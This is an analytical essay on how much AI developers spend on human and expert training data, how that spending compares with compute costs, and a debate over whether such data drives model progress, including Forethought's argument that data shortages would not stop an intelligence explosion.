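Depue's $7 billion is plausible as a run rate. Mercor and Handshake account for about $3 billion of it at their mid-2026 levels. Scale AI had expected $2 billion for 2025, which leaves about $2 billion for Surge AI, Turing and other vendors. But adding up vendors' revenue can count the same money twice. When Scale AI used Mercor to find software engineers in 2024, the payments for their work would have counted toward both companies' revenue.

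Only part of the $7 billion goes to people. If every vendor paid out the same share as Mercor, workers would receive between $4.2 billion and $4.9 billion. Some of the rest pays for inference, which means running models. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. "Salaries" must mean those of its own staff, because three times its contractors' pay would exceed its revenue.

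Vendor revenue also excludes work that developers do themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Developers that build their own environments avoid the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret. Chinese developers also often build in-house because they find vendors' data poor, according to Nathan Lambert, quoted in bayesiansapien (2026).

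Spending has clearly grown, but by an uncertain amount. If the total for all vendors is $7 billion in 2026, it must have risen less than about eightfold since 2024, when Scale AI alone had $870 million in revenue and other vendors had revenue too. Some vendors have grown much faster than the total, partly because they started from almost nothing and perhaps also because they took business from competitors.

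### Labelling and the cost of computing

In the ddkang post, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang compared labelling and computing costs for 2024. They estimated that the combined revenue of data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. They also estimated that labelling costs had grown 88-fold since 2023, while computing costs had grown 1.3-fold.

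The 3.1 ratio depends on what the revenue and computing totals include. Vendors' revenue covers everything their customers bought, including data for unreleased models and work unrelated to language models, such as labelling photographs. The computing total covers only the final training run of each of the six models. It excludes the experiments developers run to decide how to train a model, which also use some of the human data.

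Final runs are a small part of the computing that developers use for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies that had just published accounts to list their shares, the figures were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). With a share of 10%, the comparison becomes

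labelling ÷ research computing = (labelling ÷ final runs) × (final runs ÷ research computing)
= 3.1 × 0.10
= 0.31

Human data then costs about a third as much as computing instead of three times as much. The ratio of human data cost to computing cost would be 0.70 with MiniMax's share and 0.38 with Z.ai's.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies one company's share to six developers and the two estimates don't cover the same models. For OpenAI, Zhu and Kang counted GPT-4o, while the 9.6% includes other runs, such as the one for GPT-4.5. But a cruder comparison supports the same conclusion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, nearly six times Scale AI's revenue from all its customers.

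Zhu and Kang describe their figure as a marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of training one more model once the research is done. The final training run is therefore the right measure of computing cost. But much of the labelling cost isn't marginal, because a developer can reuse the same tasks for its next model.

The 88-fold growth can't describe the market as a whole. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor largely drives it, and they don't expect such rates to continue. Mercor was small in 2024, so it could have had little effect on a total that included Scale AI. If Scale AI's revenue had tripled from $290 million to $870 million while Mercor's rose from $1 million to $100 million, their combined revenue would have grown 3.3-fold, but the average of their growth rates would have been 51.5-fold. A figure as high as 88 is therefore more likely to reflect growth at a company that started tiny than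 growth in what developers spent.

Zhu and Kang add two examples in which the amount of data is public. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 items, using about $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per item, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a small model for database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000. They note that the data would still cost more than the computing even if the assumed price were ten times too high.

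These examples estimate what it would cost to have people produce the data from scratch, which may be far more than anyone paid. At $100 each, the 88,000 problems used for DeepSeek-R1 would cost $8.8 million to replace, but many came from exams and competitions, so DeepSeek did not have to pay anyone to write them. Replacement cost gives some indication of how valuable human work is to a model, but little indication of whether developers are buying more of it.

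### What developers plan to buy

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. They compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double its 2025 figure. Anthropic's figure is about 5% of OpenAI's. Anthropic is the smaller company, so the share would be higher against its own computing budget, and environments are only one of the things it buys. Barber and Denain still expect spending on computing to be much larger than spending on environments.

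Chinese developers are adding to the demand for human data. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more of them as customers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Chinese data companies are growing too. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was discussing an investment of about $300 million that would value it at $2.5 billion. A record of how someone used a piece of software can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and single orders run into the millions of yuan.

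Some of these buyers have become more careful. Huxiu describes Chinese developers that now calculate the return on their data purchases and run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a dataset to see what the data adds. They have also blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. Some vendors reportedly sell machine-written data with an expert's endorsement, and any total for spending on human data would include those sales.

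US developers have cut back before. Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, notes that data companies' customers reduce their spending from time to time and that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets for a full year. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, she doubts that the newer firms have any lasting advantage over one another. Mercor expects to depend less on AI developers. It has told investors that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with start-ups and large businesses providing the rest, 茄子 reports. That could happen without AI developers spending less, if Mercor's other business grows faster.

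### Whether expert data drives progress

Spending on human data shows what developers think is worth buying, but well-informed people disagree about how much of the models' improvement it explains.

Depue argues that developers are running short of data for the computing power they have. He estimates the useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects pre-training to exhaust it soon. Hard problems for reinforcement learning are also running out online. In his view, models do worst on subjects the web barely covers, such as procedures that a company's staff know but have never written down. He credits much of the past year's visible progress to focused collection of text, tasks and environments, citing OpenAI's strength in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity as examples.

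He also expects data to become more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises a model's success rate by one percentage point may be worth little at first, but a great deal if it takes the model from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. He therefore forecasts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending would have to nearly double every year from $7 billion to reach that level. His forecast includes licences for private datasets, not all of which are human data in the narrow sense.

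Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar view in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), arguing that models still need vastly more data than people do to learn a skill. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for experts, because a model must sometimes produce a correct solution before training can make that solution more likely. He therefore thinks developers need at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning.

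One objection is that larger models learn more from each example, so the need for data may shrink as models grow. Patel answers with a formula for the loss in pre-training:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Making the model infinitely large removes the middle term, so the developer could use less data, increasing the last term until the loss returned to its original level. Patel calculates from published constants that this would cut the data needed only about tenfold, whereas he estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models. However, the formula describes ordinary text and may not hold for tasks that experts write for reinforcement learning.

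Patel's other main evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, a figure he takes from Epoch AI. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface but can't see its training methods. He argues that catching up would be harder if the methods mattered most. This is weak evidence for the importance of human data, because a competitor that copies a model's answers also benefits from the training methods behind them. Denain and Wu also point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, but Denain and Wu find the evidence on how companies catch up inconclusive.

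Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks expert data matters much less. He estimates that if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having experts make or label individual items, AI progress would be less than 25% slower, so a year's progress would take less than 16 months. This estimate is his judgement, not an experimental result.

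He argues in part that developers spend much more on researchers and on computing for experiments. He also distinguishes producing data from researching which data to produce. For example, the web-text collection FineWeb improved on OpenWebText through better filtering, which researchers can study with computers without hiring experts. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* quotes him crediting most gains in pre-training data to "science on better understanding what data sets are good", along with tedious work on filtering. He thinks RL environments improved for similar reasons, as developers learned what to build and had models do much of the building.

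Greenblatt adds that most labelling requires good general judgement, and rarely requires the labeller to know more than the model. Skills also seem to carry over between fields. He says Anthropic doesn't appear to hire large numbers of mathematicians and security specialists as labellers, yet its models keep getting better at mathematics and cybersecurity.

Depue uses the same two fields to argue the opposite, but Depue and Greenblatt may be describing the same work. Suppose a developer's research team has models generate thousands of security exercises, then tests and repairs them. Depue, who mentions "dedicated research teams" among the causes of recent progress, would call this data collection, while Greenblatt would call it research. Both could be right that the exercises improved the model, and neither would expect their cost to appear in a vendor's accounts. A developer can therefore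 depend heavily on data without relying much on people paid to produce it.

Patel and Greenblatt disagree more substantially about how far a skill learned in one area helps in another. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel observes that developers pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. But a developer with a research budget in the billions might buy Excel tasks for a small, quick improvement that customers will pay for, even if its models would have acquired most of the skill anyway.

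Greenblatt's argument from cost has a similar weakness, because an input can be cheap and still matter a great deal. Suppose a developer that spends $19 billion on research computing cuts its spending on expert data from $1 billion to $100 million. It saves $900 million, or about 5% of its computing bill. If its progress then slows by 10%, well within Greenblatt's 25% limit, the $900 million was probably better spent on data than on more computing. Developers could therefore be right to spend more than $100 million even if Greenblatt is right about the limit.

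Nobody has published a test of such a cap, but the experience of Chinese developers may come closest. If the six largest spend a combined $500 million a year with US vendors, they average about $83 million each, which is already below Greenblatt's limit. They are not far behind US developers. But they also buy from Chinese vendors and build their own environments, and at least one has trained on the answers of a US model whose developer paid for expert data. Their progress is evidence that one company can advance quickly without a large budget for US vendors, but not that the whole field would if no company had one.

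There is some direct evidence that expert tasks teach models skills they lack. Mercor had specialists prepare 1,928 tasks and used them to post-train a large Qwen model. EconoTimes, citing the company's guide, reports that the share of 480 separate tasks the model completed on the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. But Mercor was testing its own product, and the reported result doesn't include a model trained on the same number of machine-written tasks. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge AI played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

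Greenblatt's position fits the evidence best in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. The evidence better supports Depue and Patel on office and professional work, which leaves few public records and is hard to grade without an expert's criteria. Barber and Denain found demand for new environments growing in this kind of work.

### When models pass the experts

If developers buy human data to teach models what experts know, that data may lose its value once models know more than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this possibility as part of the larger question of whether a shortage of data could prevent an intelligence explosion. The essay uses that term for a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

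Forethought distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A developer may need more data of a kind it already has, better examples of a skill its data already covers, or examples of a skill its data lacks entirely. Shortages of quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. A shortage of coverage could delay the automation of AI research, because models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. Leading models' poor results on *TASTE*, where they had to choose between research proposals, suggest that this gap exists.

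Once models match the best human researchers, data quality becomes the harder problem. Today a developer can improve its data by hiring better experts or by building tasks from software that people have written. Beyond the level of the best experts, models would have no one to copy and would have to create better examples than any they had seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

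A constant handicap of this kind would slow progress but not stop it from speeding up. If three successive advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each would still take half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the whole process. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the handicap may be small.

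Models would still need to learn thousands of ordinary jobs. Forethought thinks automated researchers would first invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience. People would still supply data, but mostly by doing their normal jobs. The main obstacle might be employers who refuse to share records of how their businesses work, although Forethought expects competition to weaken their resistance.

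All of this depends on the new way of learning. In his December 2025 essay, Patel called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would work out how to build a system that has it. Forethought responds to a related doubt, whether a method invented on computer tasks would work in the rest of the economy. It points out that learning methods often carry over to new fields even when trained models don't. AlphaZero, for example, used one method to master both chess and Go. This is a good reason to expect such a method to be widely useful if researchers find it, but it gives weaker support to the idea that AI systems that learn inefficiently will find it.

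### How the four measures have changed

In recipes published in 2023 and 2024, the number of human labels per model fell from 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 to no new ones for Tülu 3. The count at leading US companies is unknown and may not have fallen. If Anthropic had spent all of the $1 billion it discussed on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would have bought 500,000 to 5 million tasks. The number of human judgements per answer graded has almost certainly fallen, now that developers rely on answer keys and rubrics.

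Spending on human data has risen, and this is the best-supported of the four results. It holds even if Depue's total is much too high, because AI developers paid Mercor alone about $560 million in six months of 2026, and Mercor had barely started this business in 2023.

Human data's share of total development cost may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's research computing spending is on course to rise 3.8-fold, from $5 billion in 2024 to about $19 billion in 2026. If that growth is typical, $7 billion of vendor revenue in 2026 would be a larger share than in 2024 only if all vendors together earned less than about $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI earned $870 million that year, so the answer depends on whether its competitors together earned more or less than about $1 billion. Either way the share is small, since the whole $7 billion is little more than a third of what OpenAI alone expects to spend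 on research computing in 2026.

Losing human data would hurt models more in some skills than in others. For everyday chat, summaries and mathematics with known answers, developers can now replace most new human labels with little or no loss of quality, so dependence has probably fallen since 2023. For professional work it has probably risen, because models are now good enough to attempt tasks that only specialists can set and grade. Developers that compare models trained with and without the data they buy know the most about this, but they have a commercial reason not to publish the results.
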